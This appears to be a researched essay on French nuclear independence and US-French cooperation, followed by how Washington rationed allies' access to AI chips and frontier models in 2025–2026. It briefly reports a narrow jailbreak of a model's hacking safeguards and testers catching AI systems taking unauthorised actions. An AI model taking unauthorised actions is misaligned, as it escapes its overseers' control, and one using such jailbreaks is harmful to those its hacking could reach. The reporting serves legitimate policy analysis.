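French control over the bombers was not perfect either. During a readiness drill at Orange air base, one crew took off with a live nuclear bomb because a faulty display showed their mission as real. Following procedure, they ignored repeated attempts to call them back. They gave up only when they reached the refuelling point and found no tanker. De Gaulle's chief of staff did not tell him about the incident.

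### Missiles without warning

In 1971 France added land-based missiles in 18 silos on the Albion plateau in Provence. After Washington refused to transfer a complete guidance system, two French companies built one, though they relied on American patents and know-how, according to Pelopidas and Philippe. The missile could turn no more than 60 degrees to either side of a fixed direction, so France could fire it only towards the Soviet Union. This contradicted de Gaulle's talk of defence in all directions, but it mattered little because France had no other likely nuclear enemy.

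The lack of a warning system was much more serious. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported in 1972 that a surprise Soviet missile attack would very probably destroy all 18 silos. It rated the Mirage IVs' chances "very poor" even if France had time to spread them over more airfields. The committee thought the force could work only if France struck first, and found it "virtually impossible" to imagine France doing so. According to the State Department, American officials told the French in August 1973 that 38 Soviet missiles would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the land-based forces unless France obtained some warning. The French minister replied that early warning was the one thing France could not achieve.

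Missile submarines largely solved this problem because the Soviet Union could not find them and so could not target them. Pelopidas and Philippe choose 1974 as their dividing line mainly because France's third submarine entered service that year, which made it possible to keep one at sea constantly. Even that date may be too early. A French admiral learned in an interview that only 1.9 submarines were available on average between July 1974 and August 1976, slightly too few to guarantee a constant patrol. An essay in La Vie des idées (2023), a French online journal, finds that France had no credible deterrent before 1979.

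### Is doubt enough to deter?

General Pierre Gallois, the strategist whose arguments Kennedy had rejected at Palm Beach, held that a small force could deter an attacker even if its bombers had a poor chance of getting through. He reasoned that an attacker would hold back unless certain of stopping every French bomb, because the possible loss of several cities would outweigh the limited gain from attacking France.

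Pelopidas and Philippe answer that Gallois himself set a minimum condition when he wrote that the survival of the retaliatory forces "needs to be assured". A force that a surprise attack could destroy on the ground did not meet that condition. Gallois had helped draw up the bomber's specifications and had been Dassault's head of sales, but in 1963 he privately told an American intelligence source that the Mirage force was already obsolete. De Gaulle believed that Gallois had denied saying so.

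This is a good answer to Gallois's argument as he stated it, but it doesn't refute the basic idea. A very poor chance of survival is still a chance, and range calculations cannot show how much risk a Soviet leader would have accepted. There is little Soviet evidence. In March 1964 the Soviet embassy in Paris reported the view that French weapons could play no significant role for some years at least. Pelopidas and Philippe found no sign that the Mirage IV influenced the design of Soviet interceptors. In October 1970, by one French account, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev invited President Georges Pompidou to turn a launch key and told him, "You have just destroyed France." This evidence suggests that Moscow did not take the force very seriously, but we can't tell from it what Moscow would have done in a crisis over France.

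The historians Dominique Mongin and Maurice Vaïsse responded to the article in *Cold War History* in 2023. The article drew on interviews with the programme's veterans that Mongin had helped with around 1990, and Vaïsse had given Pelopidas and Philippe access to them. In a history he wrote with Jean Doise, Vaïsse calls the deterrent "a reality in 1969 even if it has just become operational". His view is closer to Pelopidas and Philippe's than it looks, because in 1969 France could have launched a nuclear attack but could not yet count on being able to retaliate after a Soviet one. The ability to retaliate mattered more for a country that promised only to answer aggression, which favours the later date.

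Other defenders of the force go further than the evidence allows. Gallois's biographer, Christian Malis, writes that the Mirage IV could fly to most of its targets and back, but when Grimal was looking for tankers in 1961, he assumed a desperate, one-way attack. McGeorge Bundy, who told Kennedy in 1962 that the planned force "could only be a danger to all", wrote in 1988 that by 1969 it was comparable to Britain's. But in 1969 Britain had missile submarines on patrol and France had none.

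### Drawing in the United States

A force too weak to deter the Soviet Union by itself might still have protected France by bringing in the United States. If Soviet armies attacked, France could fire its few weapons at Soviet cities without asking Washington. The Soviet Union might then hit American forces or cities in reply, or the United States might strike first because it expected a Soviet attack. Soviet leaders who foresaw this would have to assume that attacking France could lead to war with the United States. Political scientists call this a catalytic strategy, because the small force sets off a much larger reaction.

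In May 1962 Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador in Washington, wrote to his foreign minister that the French force was mostly meant to trigger the American one "without the Americans being consulted". De Gaulle privately told Peyrefitte in 1963 that the alliance did not oblige the United States to come to France's side immediately, and called the French force "the starter". Pelopidas and Philippe conclude that the weapons France built were better suited to this strategy than to independent deterrence.

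De Gaulle seems to have wanted a force that could both deter Russia and draw in the Americans. In a note of 3 May 1963 to his chief military adviser, he wrote that France would have to strike Russia as soon as it came under attack, and that its open resolve to do so might have some deterrent effect. He added that the strike might also bring in the Americans, whose forces were "the only really effective means" of defending continental Europe. He had asked for a veto over American nuclear weapons in 1958, and by 1963 he hoped that France could trigger their use.

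The theory had an obvious weakness. An American president who thought France had started a nuclear war on its own could tell Moscow that the United States was staying out. Moscow might not believe him, since hundreds of thousands of American troops were in West Germany, and the theory depended on that doubt. France therefore had some influence over an American decision only as long as the United States remained committed to Europe. This was a reasonable way for a weak ally to use its position, but it was a form of dependence. The strategy also gave McNamara a strong reason to oppose small national forces.

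### Nixon changes the policy

President Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, reversed the policy of denial that Bundy had set out in 1964. De Gaulle resigned that April. The French armaments ministry made the first approach in December 1969, asking the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles, according to Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011), which reprints the National Security Archive's announcement of declassified documents that its analyst William Burr published that year. Nixon and Pompidou tacitly agreed on the possibility of nuclear cooperation when they met in February 1970.

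According to the Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971), Nixon loosened the restrictions on computers in March 1971 and offered France some technical help with missiles, as long as this help did not give it "a distinct new capability". American experts could make existing French missiles more reliable but could not help with new ones. Nixon also authorised talks on nuclear safety. The French weapons laboratory benefited little from the looser computer restrictions, and was still waiting for an American export licence in 1975.

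The missile work dealt with ordinary but important faults. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, later listed them for the French, and the State Department published the record. The Americans had helped bond the solid fuel to the missile casing, stop corrosion in high-pressure nitrogen tanks, improve electrical connectors and reduce the danger of an accidental launch inside a submarine. They had also worked on the unreliable gyroscopes, because when one drifted, the submarine had to surface and take a bearing from the stars, which could give away its position. The submarines were meant to avoid the weaknesses of France's bombers and silos, and American advice made them safer to operate and harder to find.

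By 1973 the French wanted much more American help. Robert Galley, who had run the Plan Calcul and was now minister of the armed forces, went to Washington in secret in July. He told Kissinger that France was about fifteen years behind and would not reach the American level of 1969 until 1982, by which time Soviet defences might have made its missiles obsolete. He asked whether the United States would bring France up to the standard of Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, within a year and a half. According to the State Department, France wanted the knowledge to make its own missiles rather than buy American ones.

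Galley also claimed that France was ahead of Britain in re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, explained that the British had never had to work out how to make them because they bought theirs from an American company. Galley thought Britain was five or six years ahead in warheads. Exclusion had forced France to learn to make things that Britain could buy, but France was still behind in warheads, for which Britain had been receiving American designs since 1958.

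### Negative guidance

American law made warheads the hardest subject. Kissinger told Galley that in theory France was now as eligible for help as Britain, but he expected much stronger opposition in Congress and the bureaucracy. When they met again on 31 August, at Nixon's house in California, Kissinger suggested a workaround that he compared to a seminar. Where the Americans could not give information, they could criticise French plans: "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'"

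Under what became known as negative guidance, French designers would describe several ways of building a component, and an American expert would tell them which ones would fail. The Americans would hand over no drawings or data. The French would save the cost of testing the bad designs, much as they had in 1967, when they learned from a short British message which of their own hydrogen bomb ideas was right.

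At a meeting with Schlesinger on 24 September, Galley's first request was for help in choosing among three designs for a warhead's primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb. He offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data. According to the Pentagon's record, attached to Brent Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1973), Galley said France had chosen to make everything for its own defence instead of buying missiles as Britain did, but was "dependent upon American assistance" to avoid the expense of false starts.

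Schlesinger thought negative guidance was probably legal but called it "a delicate matter". One difficulty was that the Atomic Energy Act tested whether a country contributed to the common defence, and France had left NATO's command. Scowcroft reported that Schlesinger would go no further without instructions. In 1975 Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford, in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that helping the French to design warheads would need Congress's approval, and recommended against asking for it. But former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs, so the French probably received some. Burr's documents do not show when such guidance on warheads began.

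The public learned of the arrangement in 1989 from "The Covert French Connection", an article in *Foreign Policy* by Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who had interviewed former officials. Ullman wrote that the arrangement had "almost certainly" violated American law. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation but said it complied fully with the Atomic Energy Act and rested on the 1961 military agreement. Ullman conceded that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design and that Britain still got far more help.

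The legal argument depends on whether an answer of "no" counts as information. In practice it clearly does, since the American expert knows which design fails because the United States has paid for the tests. Bruno Tertrais, in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, accepts that Washington may have broken the spirit of the law on some points and perhaps its letter. The two governments signed a new agreement in 1985 that gave the exchanges a proper legal basis.

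### What Washington wanted in return

Kissinger told Galley that a strong France was in the American interest, and that it might turn neutral if its nuclear programme collapsed. He said much the same to American colleagues, so he probably meant it. But he also wanted to use France to divide the European Community, with which Nixon was quarrelling over trade and defence in 1973. "We must break up the Europeans," he told Schlesinger and Foster in August, according to the State Department. He called the approach to Galley "a totally cynical exercise" and said the French should get nothing but "tidbits". On 9 August he said he wanted to make Galley "drool", according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973).

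The Pentagon had more practical aims, which the outgoing defense secretary, Melvin Laird, set out early in 1973 in his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*. He wanted France to pay compensation for the bases that American forces had left in 1966–67, and to let supplies for American troops in Germany cross its territory again. He advised against presenting this as a bargain, but wrote that the French should not feel they could get something "without continuing to give in return". In June, however, Nixon told Pompidou that he attached no political conditions to his offer of help.

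American officials treated their help to the French force as a source of leverage. In February 1974 France refused to join the other oil-importing countries in a common front at a conference in Washington. In March the Pentagon made plans to freeze or slow its missile and safety cooperation with France, according to the Office of the Historian. That December, France offered 100 million dollars for the bases the United States had lost there, and President Ford accepted. In February 1975 Kissinger and Schlesinger agreed to resume cooperation, but slowly. "We have to dribble this out," Kissinger said, "so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage."

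By accepting help, de Gaulle's successors gave up some of the freedom that exclusion had given him in 1966. But the leverage this created was modest. Freezing the help could delay French improvements and make them more expensive, but France could keep operating the weapons it had.

In June 1975 Ford approved a larger programme in his *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*. American experts could now help with the next French submarine missile, the M-4. They could advise on releasing several warheads over one target, but not on MIRVs, which can send warheads from one missile to different targets. They could also discuss quieter submarines, stronger silos and ways to protect missiles against nuclear explosions. Ford excluded the secret weapons data that the Atomic Energy Act protected.

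Even then, the Americans did not tell the French everything. The Pentagon already held samples of French warhead materials and wanted to expose them to an underground nuclear test in Nevada that October. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended going ahead on condition that nobody told the French, and Kissinger agreed. They recognised that the French needed only to hear that the materials had survived, and that an enthusiastic official might well tell them.

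Burr told Space Daily that nobody could say how much France had gained from American help, because French files remained closed, but that France must have seen some benefit since it kept asking for more. In 1973 Galley hoped the help would let France build by 1978 or 1979 the weapons it would otherwise have by 1984. The M-4, the first French missile with several separately aimed warheads, entered service in 1985. American help may have made the M-4 cheaper and better, but the dates suggest that it did not bring the missile forward by five years.

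Tertrais argues that Washington gave France nothing it could not have developed alone, and that France always remained more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. On the evidence published so far, he is right about Britain. France made its own missiles, warheads and submarines, and the United States could not have disarmed it by ending an agreement. He may also be right that France could have managed without American help, but this leaves out the cost, and the French asked for help mainly to save money.

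### From Ottawa to 2026

In June 1974 NATO's members, including France, approved a declaration in Ottawa that acknowledged the deterrent role of the British and French nuclear forces and their contribution to the alliance's security. In twelve years the United States had gone from calling such forces dangerous to welcoming them. The declaration is evidence more of a change in American policy than in French strength, since the Pentagon had been slowing its help to France only three months earlier and American officials still thought the French silos vulnerable. France gave up very little by approving it, because it did not place any French weapon under NATO command or planning.

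The force has since become much harder to destroy and less dependent on American equipment. France closed the Albion silos in the 1990s, and it keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea. Rafale fighters carry nuclear cruise missiles, and Airbus tankers have replaced the Boeings. Some American equipment remains, including the catapults on the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which can launch nuclear-armed Rafales. Britain builds its own warheads and submarines but still gets its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

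IRIS (2026), a French research institute, attributes the policy less to mistrust of the United States than to a clear view of alliances as "useful, but never absolute". President Emmanuel Macron applied the same reasoning to France's neighbours on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. He announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total. He also offered European allies, including Germany and Poland, a part in French nuclear exercises and the possibility of temporarily hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons, so France is offering its allies much less than de Gaulle demanded from Eisenhower in 1958.

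## How has the United States ranked its allies in access to AI, and how have they reacted?

The United States has ranked its allies' access to AI by country only once, in a January 2025 export rule that it dropped two days before companies had to comply. France was in the top group. Since June 2026, Washington has limited access mainly through letters and requests to individual AI companies. One letter barred foreign nationals of every country from two models, and a later request held new models back from the British government's testers.

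### Three tiers of chip buyers

President Joe Biden's administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. It limited exports of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run AI models. Its main legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require a licence for sensitive exports. The framework's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, so a Polish company could not have escaped the limits by buying directly from a factory in Taiwan.

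*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the 18 partners in the first tier: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The third tier consisted of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Almost all other countries were in the second tier.

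France is not among the 17 restricted EU members named in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), though some accounts put it in the second tier. The 17 were the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. NATO membership did not determine a country's tier, since 19 of the United States' 31 NATO allies were in the second.

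The rule measured exports by total computing power. Officials and analysts converted the limits into numbers of H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, made by the American company Nvidia. The table combines the terms in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with CSIS's reading of the rule.

| Buyer | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
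|---|---|
| First-tier company buying for a first-tier country | None |
| Single second-tier customer placing small orders | About 1,700 a year, outside the national cap |
| Second-tier country as a whole | About 50,000 up to the end of 2027 |
| Second-tier country that aligned its export controls with Washington's | About 100,000 |
| Second-tier company with special American approval | 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
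| First-tier company with special approval, building in a second-tier country | 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country |
| Third-tier buyer | Washington would normally refuse a licence |

A company belonged to the tier of its ultimate parent, so the Paris office of a Portuguese company would have been in the second tier. The White House promised "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18 first-tier countries, but the rule required buyers to certify that they would not pass the chips on to second-tier companies without American permission. They also could not rent the chips to such companies for training the largest closed models.

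The rule restricted exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run a copy. The restriction applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if they were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about ten times the level that CSIS associates with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

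The national cap, equal to about 50,000 H100s, was generous at first. By CSIS's estimate, that many would have cost about 1.25 billion dollars, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 weaker chips. But the cap limited total computing power, so it would cover fewer chips as they got faster. It would have allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's next generation, or 13,000 of the one after that. CSIS projected that it would equal only about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. A country that used up its allowance early would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

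A second-tier company could far exceed the national cap only if it met strict security requirements and four American departments approved. CSIS describes the aim as keeping second-tier countries at least a generation behind the most capable models. Poland's immediate shortage would have been small. It objected more to the fact that Washington would set the limits for Polish companies.

The White House said it had chosen countries that protected technology well and whose technology industries fitted American security interests. CSIS infers that the White House also considered, unofficially, whether a country could be trusted to enforce export controls and stop chips from leaking to China. If enforcement counted for more than political loyalty, that would explain why France, which had left NATO's command in 1966, ranked above Poland and the Baltic states, which had firmly supported American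 policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The EU's complaint and the American withdrawal

The EU commissioners for technology and trade objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that selling it advanced chips without limits was in America's interest. They said they had raised their concerns with Biden's officials and looked forward to working with the next administration. They made no threats, which was sensible a week before Donald Trump took office.

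Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. They had a good case, since goods normally move freely between EU countries but a French company would have needed American permission to resell its chips to a Polish one. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the European technology industry's lobby, objected to the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, warned of tension inside the EU in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*. It expected that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models, and that first-tier companies would build fewer data centres there.

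Officials and AI specialists also feared that the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers, according to Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). They were probably too pessimistic about the first few years. A second-tier country could still have bought tens of thousands of chips for a public supercomputer, and the ban on renting out first-tier machines applied only to training closed models much larger than GPT-4.

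The rule would have done more immediate damage in Asia. CSIS names Malaysia as the biggest loser, because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and TikTok's Chinese owner was renting much of the space. Some second-tier countries would have gained, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia who had needed a licence for any advanced chip could have made small purchases without one. Second-tier EU members had faced no such requirement, so the rule lowered their standing.

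On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials to ignore it, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The national caps therefore never applied. The bureau said that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". This was close to the Europeans' complaint, but the protests cannot have been decisive by themselves, since Trump's officials also disliked the rule as a Biden policy and a burden on industry. The bureau promised to repeal the rule formally and replace it. In June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown still wrote, in its briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the administration's policy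 was not to enforce the rule.

Washington kept trying to shape what its allies bought. On the day it dropped the caps, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's. Two months later Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports to allies and partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The sales policy no longer ranked allies, but an ally that bought a whole package would depend on American suppliers at every level, and the sales still had to comply with American export controls.

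### Who could test Mythos?

The next difference in treatment came from an American AI company, Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and limited it to a group of selected organisations, called Project Glasswing, that would use it to secure their software. Anthropic also gave the model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. The institute cannot require companies to hand over their models, so it relies on them to volunteer.

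The British testers quickly found that Mythos Preview could complete their institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Other European governments could not check this for themselves. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a Mythos model only in September, after months of talks, and it tested the next version, Mythos 5.

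Anthropic made this choice without an American export order. The government first used export controls to block access to an AI model in June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor (Rozenshtein 2026). Anthropic was therefore free under export law to give Mythos Preview to ENISA in April. Britain's existing testing institute and working relationship with the company probably helped British officials, but neither gave Britain any right to the model.

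### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. The company added safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model for hacking. Before the launch, the British institute, the American government and several private testers had tested those safeguards by attacking them.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

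The order treated all foreign nationals alike instead of ranking allies, so a British government tester had the same status as a Russian one. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, made the government's case publicly. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused their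 request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic accepted that no safeguard was perfect and said applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

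Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic was losing customers, and Sacks was defending an administration already fighting the company in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This makes it hard to see the order as a considered policy on what foreigners may use. Allies seem to have lost access because of a quarrel between Washington and an American company, with the security concern as the immediate trigger.

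The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown, the department relied first on its power under the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it require a licence by letter, without first publishing a rule, when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person.

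It was also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
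- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A complete ban would then make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which was the point in dispute.
- **Any use of the model.** The letter treated remote access itself as an export. The department had told companies the opposite about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it this power. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed.

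An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Allied governments had no comparable complaint under the rule, because American export law gives them no right to American technology.

### Trusted partners and Pax Silica

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that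 it had shared their names with officials.

Unlike the 2025 ranking, this one sorted organisations instead of countries. A French engineer at an American power company on the list could use Mythos 5 again, while a French power company could not. Under the Diffusion Framework, France and its companies would have been in the top tier.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Most accounts say Washington lifted them on 30 June, though The Next Web says July. Ordinary foreign customers therefore lost the model for about two and a half weeks. That was much shorter than the years France spent waiting for an American computer, but the cut-off took effect within hours and affected existing users. A chip limit would have slowed new purchases but left existing data centres running.

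The EU still joined Pax Silica in late June, the same month as the shutdown, despite earlier opposition from France. Pax Silica is a US-led partnership meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chips. Membership may help protect supplies of materials and hardware, but it would not have prevented the shutdown, because the service ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

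### Britain loses its early access, then regains it

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. The *Financial Times* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it for testing, the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American bodies had received it. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September but could not get the new version either, so for this model Britain no longer had better access than the EU.

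At first this looked like Anthropic's decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit the model. But Anthropic had said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

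Two weeks later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. He also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". He said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time.

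If so, the policy had not previously limited Britain's access much. The institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June and, in the weeks around the release of Mythos 5.1, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. Washington may have finished its own checks earlier for those models, or may have worried more about Mythos 5.1. Either way, Washington probably had more to do with the gap than the first reports suggested. The company had good reason to comply with the request, even though it was not a legal order, because it had lost its two best models to such an order in June.

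British ministers avoided criticising Anthropic or Washington. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with the company and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. Privately, officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to suit the administration. Keegan McBride, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on the testing institute for more than another two years "unserious". He argued that Washington now treated its lead in AI as a security asset and might see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology.

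Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the loss was bad for safety everywhere, since the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists' rights over AI, wanted governments to make testing compulsory. A British law could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain, but it would have little force over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech, although the official who explained the policy to *Politico* did not mention such regulation.

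The White House gave way within three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American companies could again share models with the institute before release. In *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, Reuters saw a softer attitude to international safety work. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. He had lobbied for it and partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

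In return for access, Britain could offer testing, which benefits American companies when it finds faults before criminals do. The institute has more than a hundred technical staff, according to Narayan's 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic systems taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Few other allies could be as useful, which may explain why Britain recovered its access so quickly, while ENISA had needed months of talks to see an older model.

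The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. Britain still needs consent from both Washington and the developer, and a developer can restrict a model on its own initiative. On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, citing safety, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

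## Could a shut-out ally do with AI what France did with the bomb?

If the United States cut France off from American AI, France could keep running a capable model of its own, but it could not expect to match the best American ones. On 29 October 2026 the Paris company Mistral published Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model trained from scratch in its own European data centres. France therefore already has a working model, whereas it had no working bomb when Congress readmitted Britain to nuclear cooperation in 1958. But those data centres use American-designed chips made in Taiwan. An AI model also falls behind its rivals within months, while France's plutonium bombs of 1964 could have destroyed a city just as well ten years later.

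### People, computing power and money

Mistral's founders, like some of the CEA's first scientists, learned their trade in foreign programmes. Bertrand Goldschmidt had studied plutonium in Chicago. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, to found the company in April 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Their science team has since grown from three people to about 300 (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The CEA's weapons department was about twice that size in the late 1950s, with about 600 staff.

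Large 4 is a good model but not a leading one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI systems carry out programming tasks by themselves, it scored 41 per cent, about the same as the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Mistral reported that graders who compared Large 4's code with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without knowing which was which, preferred Large 4's in only 22 per cent of cases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks it tenth of 23 models on general ability. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China but places it behind the leading Chinese ones.

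Europe is much weaker in computing power than in talent. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in September that Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States three-quarters (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde*). Europeans control less than that 5 per cent. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wrote the same month that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe serve American technology companies, according to a Chinese account of his article (冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊*).

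Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, in a cluster that Nolan puts at 10 megawatts. By 2030 it hopes to have a gigawatt, a hundred times as much. To help it raise the money, a group of European companies including ASML, Capgemini and Amadeus has promised to buy computing capacity from it for several years. Draghi thinks Europe needs many more such commitments, because investors will not pay for a data centre without long-term customers. Building one also takes 42 months in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States, mainly because of permits and grid connections.

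European public spending on AI computing is small by industry standards. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that total European investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories", which give researchers and companies access to them, should reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* reported that the European Commission announced a further €20 billion plan for much larger sites in 2025. The Commission invited bids for up to seven of them in July 2026. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) says that Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster from a competitor. That is $15 billion a year, more than the €10 billion Europe expected to invest over seven years.

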